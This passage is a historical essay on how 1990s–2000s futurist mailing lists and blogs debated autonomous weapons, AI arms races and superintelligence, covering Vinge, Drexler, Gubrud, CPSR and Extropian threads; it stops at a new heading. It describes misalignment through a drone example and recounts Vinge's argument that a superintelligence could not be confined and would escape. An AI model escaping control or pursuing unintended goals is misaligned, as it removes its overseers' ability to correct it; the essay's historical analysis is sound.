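# Military AI and superintelligence in early online futurist communities, and how the study of autonomous weapons and of AI alignment came apart

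## The mailing lists, their members and the terms they used

In the 1990s and 2000s, a loose circle of futurists argued by email, and later on blogs, about technologies that might remake human life: molecular nanotechnology, life extension, space settlement and, increasingly, machines smarter than people. They readily discussed war, and the same people, sometimes in the same thread, wrote about robot weapons, a race between states to build the first superhuman AI, and what such a machine might do to its makers. Since about 2009, two separate groups have worked on these concerns. One, made up of roboticists, lawyers, arms control experts and campaigners, seeks limits on weapons that choose their own targets. The other, the AI safety community, works on catastrophic harm from general AI, chiefly from systems whose goals their makers did not intend.

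### The terms

Much of the vocabulary that both groups now use dates from after the early posts, so it is easier to define the terms first. The example used here is an armed drone that flies over a valley and kills a family of farmers.

Suppose a drone kills some farmers. If its operator knew who they were and ordered the attack, the drone worked as its user wanted, and the harm is misuse. If the operator wanted to kill only soldiers, but the drone's classifier, the software that sorts camera images into soldiers and civilians, mistook a hoe for a rifle, the harm is a malfunction. But the drone might also have correctly identified the farmers and killed them anyway, because its makers had instructed it to prevent attacks on a road and its plan for doing so was to kill anyone who came near. In that case, nobody ordered the deaths and no part broke. This is misalignment, in which a system pursues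 a goal that its makers or users did not intend.

The cause matters because the remedies have little in common. A better camera does not prevent a murderous order, and may help the drone carry it out. Perfect obedience would fix the drone that guards the road too aggressively, but would leave a murderous operator with a weapon that carries out every order. The line between malfunction and misalignment is blurry in simple machines. If the classifier learned from photographs in which every man with a long tool was a soldier, its mistake could be described as either. Asking what happens as the system gets more capable helps to distinguish them. Better perception stops the drone from confusing a hoe with a rifle, but a more capable road-guarding drone closes the road more thoroughly.

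An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. If a person must approve each attack, there is a human in the loop and the drone is not autonomous, though the farmers could still die in any of the three ways. The definition depends on who decides to attack, not on how intelligent the weapon is. A drone needs only narrow AI, meaning a system for one kind of task. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), a phrase that the physicist Mark Gubrud used in a 1997 paper on nanotechnology and security, means AI that can do nearly any intellectual task a person can do, whether or not it is used as a weapon.

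The philosopher Nick Bostrom (1997), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, defined superintelligence, the level above AGI, as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". He counted social skills and wisdom among those fields, as well as creativity in science. The definition leaves open what the intellect is made of and whether it is conscious. It excludes companies and the scientific community, which can do things no individual can but are not intellects and are worse than a single brain at many tasks, such as holding a conversation. The same reasoning excludes an army with a million drones.

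Bostrom also estimated when superhuman AI would arrive. He put the brain's computing power on the order of 10¹⁷ operations a second, based on about 10¹¹ neurons, each with some 5,000 synapses carrying about 100 signals a second of perhaps 5 bits each. The roboticist Hans Moravec had arrived at 10¹⁴, a thousand times lower, by scaling up from the computing needed to do what the retina does. The fastest supercomputer of December 1997 managed 1.5 × 10¹². If speed doubled every 12 to 18 months, machines would pass the lower figure between 2004 and 2008 and the higher one between 2015 and 2024. Someone would also have to find the right learning rules and initial structure, but Bostrom thought superhuman AI likely within the first third of the new century, the same period for which people were already imagining robot weapons.

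This circle took its central word, "Singularity", from an older essay, Vernor Vinge's *Technological Singularity* (1993), written for a symposium that NASA's Lewis Research Center co-sponsored. Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, argued that technology would soon create minds greater than human ones, and that our existing models of the world would fail past this point, which he called the Singularity. He thought it could come about through AI, computer networks that "wake up", close links between people and computers, or biology. He wrote that he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030.

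Vinge explained the mechanism by quoting the statistician I. J. Good, who had written in the 1960s that designing machines is an intellectual activity. A machine better than people at every intellectual activity could therefore design a still better machine, which could do the same, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good added the condition that the first machine be docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control. Vinge thought this condition was the problem, because such a machine would not be humanity's tool, any more than humans are the tools of rabbits.

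Vinge thought governments could not decline to build superintelligence, even if all of them were in deadly fear of it. He argued that the advantage from each advance in automation, "economic, military, even artistic", is so compelling that a ban merely ensures that somebody else gets the advance first. He also doubted that a superintelligence could be confined, as the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler had proposed, because a mind that ran a million times faster than the people confining it would have years of its own time to find a way out. He expected building rules into the machine to fail too, because rules strict enough to work would make it less able than an unrestricted rival, and human competition would favour the rival.

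This last step links the arms race to the loss of control, because competition favors the machines that are hardest to govern. Applied to the drone, it implies that armies will prefer the model with fewer restrictions on its targets. But Vinge was writing about superhuman minds, and it is not obvious that a narrow machine would be much less effective if it had a list of things it must not hit. The argument also infers inevitability from advantage, which assumes that no agreement between rivals could hold. An arms control expert would dispute that assumption.

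### From nanotechnology to LessWrong

Drexler's readers were among the first to gather online. The Foresight Institute, which Drexler and Christine Peterson founded in 1986 to prepare for molecular nanotechnology, held conferences. Enthusiasts also talked on sci.nanotech, a group on Usenet, the network of public discussion boards that predates the web. Many of the same people joined the Extropians mailing list, which began in 1991 or 1992. They coined the word "extropy" to mean the opposite of entropy. The philosopher Max More led the Extropy Institute, which ran the list. The Observer (1995) found programmers, philosophy graduates, scientists and libertarians among the Extropians, and reported that some had planned new countries on old oil tankers. *A double feature on the extropians* (2023) names Bostrom, Drexler, the economist Robin Hanson, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky and the cryptographers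 Hal Finney, Wei Dai and Nick Szabo as prominent members.

Timothy May (1996), in *Noise and the Nature of Mailing Lists*, recalled that for most of 1993 the Extropians list was busier than Cypherpunks, a well-known cryptography list that he also wrote for. Complaints about noise led the organisers to try ratings for posters and even quotas on posts, which May thought did more harm than the noise. He left by early 1994. Statistics that James Wilson (1994) forwarded that June, in *Extropians List Statistics 5/23*, show only 24 messages, about three a day. By January 1996, May had heard from others that the list carried less than one message a day.

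The list then revived, and a public archive was running by July 1996. *Extropians*, the archive's index for August 2000, lists 1,633 messages, more than fifty a day. Subject lines include "Kosovo War Revisited", "battlebots", "How to build a Mind" and "Fermi, The Bomb, and what if", and many others concern genetically modified rice, life extension and guns. Subscribers worried about drones or the Singularity would have received the same messages. *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list* (2026), a browsable copy of the archive, holds 130,000 messages from about 2,000 authors over some eight years. With the successor list, extropy-chat, the total is 256,000 messages over twenty years.

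The members most interested in superintelligence repeatedly tried to start separate lists. *Singularity mailing list* (1998) records two attempts that September, one list on how to achieve superintelligence and another on how to survive the Singularity. The following April Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist then nineteen years old, announced a third. Yudkowsky (1999), in *LIST: Singularitarians*, called Extropians the new list's parent and passed on complaints that it had too little discussion of what to do now, nobody with the resources to do anything, and too many poor posts. The new list would admit only approved members, and its purpose was to bring about the Singularity "as fast as possible". Its charter excluded ethics, with narrow exceptions, and the question of whether a future is desirable in principle, so members who wanted to argue about whether an army should own a drone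 would have had to do so on Extropians.

SL4 followed on 6 February 2000, according to *Timeline of the rationality community*. The name stands for Shock Level Four, the top of Yudkowsky's scale, which runs from present-day technology to the Singularity. In *Re: META: How many Transhumanist Moms and Dads?*, Yudkowsky (2000) explained that a shock level measures what a person can take in stride, although people usually took it to mean the most exotic idea someone was keen on. Somebody at level two should be able to think about exploring the galaxy "without turning a hair". The Foresight Institute's *Yudkowsky's Scale of Future Shock Levels* suggested, as a rule of thumb, that you have found your level when the lower ones seem boring and the higher ones flaky. An armed drone would sit near the bottom of the scale, so a list named after the top had no particular reason to discuss it.

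SL4 was much smaller than Extropians. Its archive's numbering had reached about 19,800 by February 2009, which suggests about six messages a day over nine years. That month, in *simplistic models of capability growth*, Johnicholas Hines (2009) was still proposing equations for how fast an AI might improve. The SL4 chat room usually held a dozen people or more, and its membership overlapped considerably with that of the Extropians' chat room. In *My Recollection of How This All Got Started*, a former subscriber to both lists remembers all kinds of wild ideas on SL4, with AGI as the big one.

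In July 2000, five months after SL4 opened, Yudkowsky and two supporters, Brian and Sabine Atkins, founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which was renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. It was the first organisation to come out of these lists that was devoted entirely to the behaviour of a future superintelligence. Its programme, which it called Friendly AI, aimed for AI whose goals are good for people and stay that way.

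People who were trying to build such systems also met on the AGI list, which was associated with the AI researcher Ben Goertzel. Goertzel and Yudkowsky were already trading comments on Friendly AI on SL4 in 2000, as Yudkowsky told the Extropians in *Re: 'friendly AI' research*. The AGI list was running by May 2003, when Yudkowsky (2003), in *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, answered the computer scientist Bill Hibbard both there and on SL4. Hibbard's first complaint was that the institute had neglected the political process. The AGI list's size in those years is unclear, but its readers were hardly a separate group. When the two men argued again, Yudkowsky (2006), in *Re: Two draft papers*, sent a single reply to SL4, the AGI list, extropy-chat and the World Transhumanist Association's discussion list.

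That November, discussion began moving from mailing lists to blogs when Hanson started Overcoming Bias, a group blog on errors in human reasoning. *Timeline of the rationality community* lists 21 contributors from an early snapshot, including Bostrom, Finney and Yudkowsky. In late 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky debated at length on the blog whether an intelligence explosion would be sudden and local, and MIRI later published the debate as a book. According to Deku-shrub's *History of Less Wrong*, Yudkowsky was frustrated by the quality of argument on SL4 and decided to write about rationality to teach the reasoning skills he thought AI safety research required.

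LessWrong, a community blog where readers vote on one another's writing, grew out of his posts and opened in February 2009. Deku-shrub reports that it had over 15,000 page views a day at its peak. *Everything-list and the Singularity*, a post recommending the new site to another mailing list, described it as sponsored by Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford and "effectively 'owned' by" Yudkowsky. At first the site barred discussion of the Singularity Institute and Friendly AI so that a community could form around rationality first. By then SL4 was in decline, and by 2011 it was almost inactive.

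### What the archives can show

The surviving posts are good evidence that someone had made an argument by a certain date, and often of who answered and how, but they are much weaker evidence of what members in general believed.

Outsiders cannot read the Extropians list's earliest posts, so they cannot check claims about what its members thought of military AI in 1992. The old list was private, and Tim Freeman (1996) explained in *History/archive of list* that publishing it would mean asking "a ton of people" for permission, so anything of value there was "essentially lost". In *Re: Nextropians*, Yudkowsky (1999) responded to hearing that nobody had archived the early days by comparing the loss to the burning of the Library of Alexandria. More (1999) replied under the same title that he had practically all of the posts and believed a couple of other people did too.

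Privacy may also have affected what people wrote. Freeman mentions that it had let members speak with some confidence that their views would not reach their employers. After 1996 they needed an anonymous remailer to have that confidence. A subscriber who worked for a defence contractor would have had an obvious reason to say less about weapons, though the number of such subscribers is unknown.

The record of the public years also has gaps and errors. According to a long-standing member who comments on *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list*, the old list had technical trouble before it was revived on a new platform, and the archive of extropy-chat starts about a year and a half after a widely used copy of the old list's archive ends. Most of the links in the messages are dead. Some dates are wrong, such as those in the index for August 2000, which run from July 1996 to February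 2036.

Comparing the number of threads about robot weapons with the number about superintelligence would be a misleading measure of concern. A few prolific people could dominate a list. In the 1994 statistics that Wilson forwarded, five addresses produced about half of the text, although those statistics cover only 24 messages from a quiet spell, too few to settle how concentrated the busy years were. Yudkowsky's 2006 reply to Hibbard would count four times, once for each list. Discussions drift away from their subject lines, and replies quote the messages they answer, so a keyword search finds the same sentence repeatedly. People who silently agreed, or who had stopped reading, posted no messages to count.

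People also changed their minds, sometimes quickly. In April 1999 Yudkowsky wanted the Singularity as soon as possible and kept the question of whether it was desirable off his list. Two years later, in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), he asked whether creating a superhuman mind would benefit the world at all.

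## Weapons and general AI as one problem, 1986 to 1997

The United States government was paying for military AI research well before the Extropians had a mailing list. Between 1983 and 1993 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds long-range research for the Pentagon, spent an extra $1 billion on computing to pursue machine intelligence. *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002) describes the plan as a pyramid, with chip manufacture at the bottom, new computer designs and AI software in the middle, and intelligent machines at the top. DARPA promised the armed services a self-driving reconnaissance vehicle, a "pilot's associate" to assist pilots in combat, and battle management systems to help commanders direct their forces.

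Even people who worked on the programme disagreed about its purpose. Robert Cooper, DARPA's director, insisted on the military applications because admirals and generals were unlikely to support a programme that offered them only better chips. Robert Kahn, who conceived the programme, cared more about the underlying technology. In the first year, applications received 14.7 per cent of a $49.1 million budget, while microelectronics and infrastructure received more than half. This split is only weak evidence that the programme was general computing research rather than weapons development, because the applications still needed preliminary study, could not yet use much money, and were due to receive a larger share later.

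### The computer scientists who objected

The programme's best-organised critics, Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR), thought it would end in "killer robots". Finn and DuPont (2020), in *From closed world discourse to digital utopianism*, trace the group to an internal mailing list at Xerox's Palo Alto research centre, where computer scientists began discussing nuclear war in 1981. CPSR soon began meeting in person, and it did most of its organising offline. It copied the chapter structure of Physicians for Social Responsibility, published a newsletter, advertised in a local newspaper and toured the country with a slide show. At its peak in 1988–89 it had 21 chapters and 3,100 paying members.

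Its members asked whether the reconnaissance vehicle would soon become a robot tank, who would program its rules of engagement, and whether any computer could recognise friendly troops in its gun sights or women and children in its path. Campaigners against autonomous weapons asked much the same questions decades later. Press coverage encouraged these worries. An undated news account, *failsafe computing*, described the aim as intelligent weapons that could fight a battle, or possibly a whole war, with hardly any people.

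In public, though, CPSR argued mostly about reliability. Lucy Suchman, a founding member, raised the question of whether to call military AI wrong or merely unworkable, and Brian Cantwell Smith, the first president, favoured the technical case. In 1984 Suchman, Smith and Severo Ornstein wrote in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that AI systems, like all computer systems, may act inappropriately in situations nobody anticipated. They concluded that such systems should not make decisions where a mistake could be devastating. This argument drew on the members' expertise, but it applied less to weapons that worked.

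RISKS, an email digest on the dangers of computer systems, began in 1985 after some council members of the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society, wanted the society to condemn the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), President Reagan's plan for an automated shield against Soviet missiles. SDI and Strategic Computing were separate programmes, but they had similar names and critics often treated them together. Both programmes came up in the first issue, according to the index in RISKS Digest (1986). The computer scientist Peter Neumann edited the digest, and its second issue included a contribution called "Can a Computer Declare War?" (Neumann, 1985).

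Much of the argument concerned whether anyone could trust the shield's software. The software engineer David Parnas had resigned from an SDI advisory panel that year and submitted eight short essays on why nobody could. In *RISKS-1.10*, Neumann (1985) published the opposing view of John McCarthy, who had coined the term "artificial intelligence". McCarthy wrote that no principle of computer science rules out writing and debugging a program for any particular task. He thought that if the physics of missile defence worked, good programmers could, with difficulty, write and verify the software, probably with some help from computer-checked proofs.

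In the same issue, Martin Moore calculated how likely it is that a trick that fools one defence platform will fool many others. If a trick that defeats one of 100 platforms has a 90 per cent chance of defeating each of the others, the chance that at least 15 respond correctly is about 7 per cent. Moore said he had no idea how common such shared failures would be. The calculation applies equally to a robot army in which every soldier runs the same program.

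RISKS readers also discussed weapons that choose their targets. In *RISKS DIGEST 4.64* (Neumann, 1987), Jon Jacky complained that a magazine story on "smart" weapons had conflated three kinds. A soldier who fires a laser-guided bomb picks the target, and someone keeps a laser on it until the bomb hits. A soldier who fires a "fire and forget" missile also picks the target, but the missile finds its own way there. An autonomous weapon picks the target itself, which is essentially the modern definition of the term. Jacky wrote of this third kind, "I have a lot of trouble with this one." The magazine's example was a bomb, then in development, that would fly a planned route until it detected something resembling a stored picture of a target, such as a railway bridge.

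Some of the anger was directed at the people who took the money. In *Against artificial intelligence in weapons*, Jacky (2023) recalls a chapter he wrote in 1987 that criticised both DARPA and the programme's "apologists among the computer scientists". People on the Usenet group comp.ai argued over whether technologists were competent to judge the uses of their work. Eugene Miya (1986), who worked at NASA, thought they should at least explain the technical issues to those who had to judge. He also brought up the molecular biologists who had restricted some of their own experiments after a meeting at Asilomar, and reported that many of them now believed doing so had harmed their field.

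The critics probably did not slow Strategic Computing much. Most computer scientists welcomed the funding, and Roland and Shiman write that CPSR's opposition raised the programme's standing in the Pentagon. The programme ended without achieving machine intelligence, and DARPA turned to high-performance computing instead. CPSR's membership had fallen to 2,100 by 1991, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a new civil liberties group, helped to rescue it with $275,000 earmarked for work on civil liberties online. By 1996, when the Extropians' public archive begins, CPSR, the main organisation of computer scientists against military AI, had largely moved on to privacy and the internet.

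### Drexler on states that no longer need people

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the book that brought many of the early futurists together, Drexler worried about machines failing, which was CPSR's main concern, but at least as much about working machines that belonged to a state. The book's central technology is the assembler, a molecular machine that could build almost anything atom by atom, including copies of itself. Drexler imagined one that could copy itself in a thousand seconds. If every copy did the same, there would be more than 68 billion assemblers after ten hours, or 36 doublings.

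A state with assemblers could make weapons in enormous numbers almost as soon as it had a design. If it also had advanced AI, machines could do the designing, and a small technical lead might quickly become a decisive military one. Drexler therefore expected that the first state to make the breakthrough could conquer its rivals if it chose to.

The same machines would change how a state could treat its own people. Even brutal rulers have needed workers and soldiers, which has limited how badly they could treat them. Replicating factories and intelligent robots would remove that need. A government could watch everyone, or it could discard the population and still prosper. This is a theory of misuse, because the machines do what the rulers want, and better control over the machines would make matters worse.

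Drexler did not think abstaining would help, because some other state would develop the technology anyway. He wanted democracies to reach it first and use it to build defences. His plan relied on the leader staying ahead and behaving well, and Gubrud disputed both assumptions in a paper eleven years later.

### Gubrud's definition of AGI

Gubrud's *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997) cites Drexler for the technology but takes its argument from Cold War strategy. Gubrud, who later campaigned against armed robots, was then at the University of Maryland. The abstract describes the work as a poster for the Fifth Foresight Conference on Molecular Nanotechnology. He was arguing against Pentagon planners who had drawn grand conclusions from the easy victory over Iraq in 1991. Iraq was a poor country with older weapons and no allies, and he thought its defeat was no guide to a war between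 equals.

The paper contains the earliest known use of "artificial general intelligence". Gubrud used the term for systems at least as complex and fast as a human brain that can learn general knowledge and draw conclusions from it. The definition also requires them to be "usable in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a human mind. They do not have to resemble a brain or be conscious. His examples are running a mine or factory, flying an aircraft, analysing intelligence and planning a battle. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, from the same year, mentions scientific creativity and social skills, while Gubrud was concerned with which people a government could replace.

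In *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, Goertzel recalls that Shane Legg, a former employee of his, suggested the term when Goertzel was looking for a book title. He says someone pointed out Gubrud's paper a few years after he and Legg had begun using the term. WIRED's 2025 account also traces the term to Gubrud, but it dates his appearance at an AGI meeting to 2006, while Goertzel remembers 2010. If Goertzel is right about Legg, AI researchers adopted the term without the arms race argument in Gubrud's paper.

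### How an automated arms race would work

Gubrud wrote that during the Cold War, people, rather than materials or technology, limited how fast countries developed and built weapons. However much they hate the enemy, engineers get tired, go home and make mistakes, and they "resist being herded into senseless wars". General AI, he argued, would remove this limit by giving a government factories and forces that it could order into action without delay, with no one inside them to refuse.

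A fully automated factory system can also make more factories, so Gubrud's argument does not strictly require molecular assemblers, although they make the process much faster. He thought the worst case would be AI and assemblers arriving together, or AI arriving first and helping to design the assemblers.

Strategists call an arms race unstable when surging ahead brings a significant advantage. If a rival can match every increase, and small differences in numbers hardly matter, nobody has much reason to hurry. Gubrud argued that self-replication makes a race unstable. Suppose two countries have identical machines that copy themselves every fifteen minutes, and one country starts an hour late. The leader has completed four doublings before the rival begins, so it has 16 times as many machines. While both keep doubling, the ratio stays at 16 to 1. A three-hour delay would make it 4,096 to 1.

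In general, the leader's advantage is 2 raised to the power of the delay divided by the replication time, so it depends heavily on the fifteen-minute figure. Gubrud gave that as a possible replication time for mature systems and said that early ones would be slower and might need vats of special fluid. By his own account, nobody in 1997 was close to building an assembler. If copying takes a day, an hour's delay leaves the latecomer about 3 per cent behind. If it takes a year, as it might for a complex of automated mines and ordinary factories, a rival would have to start four years late to be 16 to 1 behind. In that time, spies could notice the build-up and diplomats could respond to it.

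Gubrud accepted that ordinary factories would replicate far more slowly than assemblers, but he held that information technology alone might lead to "essentially the same dilemmas". The arithmetic does not support that claim for the race to build more weapons. General AI without assemblers would still be dangerous, because it would make weapons cheaper, speed up their design and remove the reluctant humans, but it would not by itself make an hour's hesitation enough to lose a war.

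The 16 to 1 advantage is also temporary if both countries have the same supply of matter and energy. When the leader runs out, its numbers stop growing, and the rival catches up an hour later. A government that knows its lead will vanish in an hour has a strong reason to use it immediately, and Gubrud saw the same pressure on a country that had built up early and in secret. How much the leader could do with its advantage is uncertain, because the machines first have to make weapons, which he expected to take further minutes or hours.

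He called the assumption of exactly matched rivals unrealistic. Dropping it makes the race less stable, at least at first. If both countries start together, but one has machines that copy themselves every 15 minutes and the other has machines that take 20, then after four hours the first country's machines have doubled 16 times and the second's 12, and the faster country is again ahead by 16 to 1. Neither government could be sure beforehand which country would be faster.

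The assumption of rough equality is harder to defend for the years before the race. Gubrud expected that a country making an all-out effort might be first by a few years at most. But if machines double every fifteen minutes, even that lead would prevent a race between equals unless the leader held back. He thought it would hold back, because its rivals would still have nuclear weapons and because politicians in a democracy would be reluctant to attack without provocation. Both are reasonable guesses about politics, but relying on them makes his scenario less certain than the mathematics of doubling suggests.

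### The incentive to strike first

Gubrud saw a reason for one side to shoot first in the oceans and in space, which no country owns and where both sides' machines would mingle. During the Cold War, submarines that the enemy could not find made a surprise attack pointless because they would survive to retaliate. Swarms of tiny sensors would find anything that large. An attacker could then order all its machines to hit their nearest opponents at the same moment, and the victim's warning could travel no faster than light. The more machines there were, the closer together they would be and the less time they would have to react.

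Nuclear weapons are the obvious difficulty, since a country that loses its robot fleet can still destroy its enemy's cities. Gubrud granted that large arsenals ought to deter such an attack, but he worried that commanders might expect to keep the fighting in space or at sea, and that deep shelters and large numbers of interceptors might persuade a government that it could survive retaliation. On the other hand, automated factories could build nuclear warheads by the million. He did not settle which effect would be stronger, and described the possible result as a new and more terrifying balance of terror, "still perhaps unstable".

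McCarthy had made a broader objection to this kind of reasoning in RISKS twelve years earlier. He observed that each new weapon had given the other side some temptation to attack before the weapon was ready, yet neither superpower had come close to doing so. Nobody could be sure how well the weapon would work or whether the enemy meant to use it, so waiting always looked better than making war certain. Gubrud also expected governments to be uncertain, but he thought secret and untested weapons would frighten them into acting. They disagree largely about how dangerous it is to wait. The governments McCarthy described could safely put off a decision for years. Those in Gubrud's scenario could not if replication were very fast, but if it were slow, McCarthy has the better historical case.

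### Losing control in the middle of a war

Gubrud cites Vinge's essay on the Singularity in the section of the paper that defines AGI. He summarizes the intelligence explosion in a sentence, then reports the view that machines will inevitably escape human control, without trying to refute it. If the Singularity is coming, he writes, the best people can do is "try to set initial conditions as we sail in".

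For Gubrud those conditions were political. He found it frightening to imagine machines surpassing human intelligence and will, and more frightening to imagine this happening while technology as a whole was "committed to warfare and divided against itself". People might then die in the crossfire between superhuman systems that had no particular quarrel with them. He compared approaching the Singularity to falling into a black hole, where the leading part of an object accelerates away from the rest until the object tears. Faster progress would likewise widen the gaps between countries and classes, and might break up the world order even if no Singularity ever came.

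Gubrud connects the arms race to the loss of control here, but only loosely. Machines "committed to warfare" might be obeying governments that are at war, which is misuse, or they might have come to pursue war regardless of what their governments want, which is misalignment. Gubrud had no account of how an AI acquires its goals, so he could not say when misuse would become misalignment. He also did not explain why a superintelligence would be safe in a world at peace. Peace would at least give people time to work on the problem, and they would not have to hand their armies to machines they did not understand.

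Vinge had concluded that no ban could work because of the military advantages of automation. Gubrud saw the same advantages but called for arms control. He suggested that governments could promise not to mass-produce weapons or prepare factories for them, and could let each other's monitors check that they kept the promise. He also wanted a treaty against weapons in orbit, continued nuclear disarmament, and an agreement, reached before anyone could get to the resources of space and the seabed, on who owns them.

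Large stockpiles are easier to detect than ideas, but monitors who find none learn little about what a country will have next week if it can go from a few machines to a full arsenal in a day. An AI program is also harder to find than a factory. Gubrud knew that a regime based on such monitoring could collapse in the first serious crisis. He thought that only an integrated security system, "in effect a single global regime", would ultimately work. He hoped that countries could build one by agreement and keep their own local laws. The Extropians, who had plans for new countries on oil tankers, were a difficult audience for this proposal.

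## Extropian debates about robot weapons and AI arms races, 1998 to 2000

Extropians were discussing Gubrud's paper by October 1998, and over the next two years they took roughly four views of robot weapons. Some admired them as progress, some expected them to start a war, some thought a hostile AI would seize them and use them as its body, and some thought superintelligence would soon make them irrelevant. Some people held more than one of these views. Yudkowsky expected a catastrophic war but also thought superintelligence would make weapons irrelevant, so he concluded that somebody should build superintelligence before the war began.

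### Gubrud's argument and the case for hurrying

Hanson had written a paper on how machine intelligence would affect the economy. He calculated that growth rates could rise tenfold or more, while wages fell as fast as computer prices. In response, Yudkowsky quoted Gubrud's warning that fully automated military production would put evenly matched rivals under pressure to strike first. Yudkowsky added that the world in Hanson's model would "probably end in the violent death of a significant fraction of mankind".

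Hanson answered on 1 October 1998, in the thread "Economic Growth Assuming Machine Intelligence". He had read Gubrud and had a long email conversation with him. He understood Gubrud's thesis to be that new technology causes military instability, which would apply to any other technology as much as to AI. He did not find this very convincing, because technology was changing much faster than it had a thousand years earlier, yet it was not clear that wars had got worse. He also asked why it counted as an objection, since he was predicting growth, wages and population while Gubrud was predicting wars, and both could be right.

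Hanson's summary leaves out the distinctive part of Gubrud's argument, that factories could copy themselves and would have no workers who might refuse. The two forecasts are also harder to combine than he suggested. If the wages of machine minds fall as fast as computer prices, so does the cost of using one to pilot an armed robot. If prices halve every 18 months, that cost falls to about a hundredth in ten years. Hanson's growth model applies to such an economy only if nobody uses the cheap pilots to destroy it. He was right, though, that Gubrud needed to show why this technology would be worse than earlier ones.

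Yudkowsky returned to the paper on 5 January 1999 in the thread "Major Technologies", calling it "the only halfway sane analysis" he had seen. He was arguing with Billy Brown, who wrote several of the list's longer messages on war. Drexler and the Foresight Institute hoped that protective nanomachines, known as active shields, would stop dangerous ones. Yudkowsky thought shields might cope with malfunctioning machines but would always lose to machines designed for war. He also expected deterrence to fail, for much the same reasons as Gubrud, and thought that nuclear powers that felt threatened might strike first.

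Gubrud had proposed arms control in response to the same danger. Yudkowsky wrote that humanity's main hope of survival was "a quick kill via AI", and he planned to lead an open-source project on the scale of Linux to achieve it. He felt he could not ask for more time because the nanotechnology company Zyvex would not wait. This fear probably contributed to the haste of the mailing list he announced that April.

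The plan makes sense only if superintelligence is less dangerous than the war. In January 1999 Yudkowsky thought keeping an AI sane was mostly a matter of not doing stupid things. In December 2004 he wrote on SL4 that he had been mistaken about the "inevitable benevolence" of superintelligences. If superintelligences are not inevitably benevolent, hurrying to build one may replace the danger of war with a larger one.

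In his reply of 6 January, Brown agreed that nanotechnology could lead to war but thought the risk depended on the order of two inventions. If machines learned to do engineering well before anyone had an assembler, the first country to arm itself with nanotechnology would lead by perhaps a few weeks, long enough to achieve complete dominance. Brown expected that country to hesitate, which would lead to a very short arms race and then a war that only some of the winning side's soldiers and leaders survived. If crude assemblers and automated engineering arrived together, governments would have time to adjust. Gubrud had also expected the leader to hold back, but in Brown's version this restraint allows the war to happen. Conquest therefore looks like the safe choice for the leader, and a rival who expected the leader to reason this way would have a strong incentive to attack early.

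### Whether superintelligence would come first

Later that month, in the thread "Nanotech Arms Race", members debated whether the subject was worth discussing. On 21 January Dan Clemmensen wrote that nanotechnology without superintelligence was essentially impossible, and asked why, if others agreed, they were talking about attack and defence.

Michael Lorrey thought nanoweapons would not need an AI, because they could follow simple instructions and then die. Lorrey added that even the smartest computer would take no initiative unless someone programmed it to. Brown answered with the example of a computer ordered to gather two million comets from the edge of the solar system, turn them into a giant projectile and smash it into the Earth. The computer would have to invent and program spacecraft, construction robots, power supplies and a communications network, and deal with whatever went wrong.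 A machine that could do this would have the abilities of a human engineering team and work millions of times faster. It would lack only the tendency to act of its own accord, and Brown thought somebody would soon add that to their copy. Three days later Brown argued that anyone who owned such a "genie machine" could easily use it to make a full superintelligence.

The claim about initiative has held up fairly well. Companies first sold language models that answered questions, and within a few years turned them into agents that carry out long tasks. Brown's point matters even if these agents have no wills of their own, because once a system can plan, people want it to act.

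Brown also gave the best answer to Clemmensen's question when he suggested that the transition might be gradual. He wrote that people could easily design a diamond shovel for an assembler to make, but that designing a robot that builds nuclear weapons would take a research project costing billions of dollars. That cost would fall toward zero as automated design improved. Until then, military nanotechnology would be expensive, and countries would compete over it as they do over other costly weapons. He saw arguments for a transition lasting anywhere from a few minutes to a few decades.

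If it lasts minutes, Clemmensen is right, and nobody should bother with weapons policy. If it lasts decades, AI will be good enough to change weapons long before it is good enough to make them irrelevant. So far, AI has taken the slower route. Brown was also closer to the truth about the hardware, since the drone warfare of the 2020s looks much more like what he described. Yudkowsky had argued that nanoweapons would favour the attacker even more than nuclear weapons do, and Brown replied that cheap robots of many sizes would be far more effective than swarms of nanobots.

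### Admiring the new weapons

Some members cared most about who would own robot weapons. In March 1999, in a thread on Extropian politics, they argued over whether armed citizens could defend themselves without a state. Brown said that 1,000 soldiers with modern equipment could easily beat 50,000 people with rifles, and that autonomous reconnaissance drones and robotic weapons would soon widen the gap. Randall Randall objected that such machines run on computers, which kept getting cheaper. Brown did not think cheaper computers would make the weapons affordable, because an army is never satisfied with its equipment while a rival might have something better.

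On 24 March Lorrey answered that armies were increasingly buying civilian products, including radio-controlled aircraft for use as small drones. Both men were partly right, since governments still pay enormous sums for a few advanced unmanned aircraft, while soldiers and insurgents also fight with modified consumer drones.

The admiration was most open a year later. *The military in 2025* (Westrup, 2000), posted to the list on 6 April, described a study that American military academies had prepared for the Department of Defense. Westrup had found it while researching a supplement for a role-playing game. The Australian writer Damien Broderick replied that the Royal Australian Air Force had interviewed him about the Singularity for a similar study. From a quick look at the website, he thought his views had been "dismissed or disappeared". Westrup had seen no particular mention of the Singularity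 in the American study either, though it did suggest that organised human aggression might be obsolete by 2025, a forecast that proved badly wrong. In a 1997 thread on the Air Force's view of 2025, Lorrey had complained that its ideas of advanced technology seemed "extremely tame to us".

Steve Pruitt took the Gulf War as evidence that no army could mount a credible conventional attack on the United States and its allies, and he expected the autonomous weapons then in development to increase that advantage. Gubrud had warned against drawing this conclusion from Iraq. Pruitt also described a plan to give every squad live data from a network of sensors so that it could act faster than the enemy could respond. He concluded that the military seemed to be preparing for "singularity-enabled warfare". Al Villalobos replied enthusiastically ("Can you say Kick-ASS!!") with figures for Boeing's unmanned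 combat aircraft, which was half the length of an F-16 fighter and could carry up to 3,000 pounds of weapons. Two prototypes were due that September.

Villalobos wondered, with a smiley, whether the Chinese army had a laboratory like the American one he was describing. If it did, the same sensors and aircraft would have been much less reassuring.

### Joy's essay and the commercial laboratories

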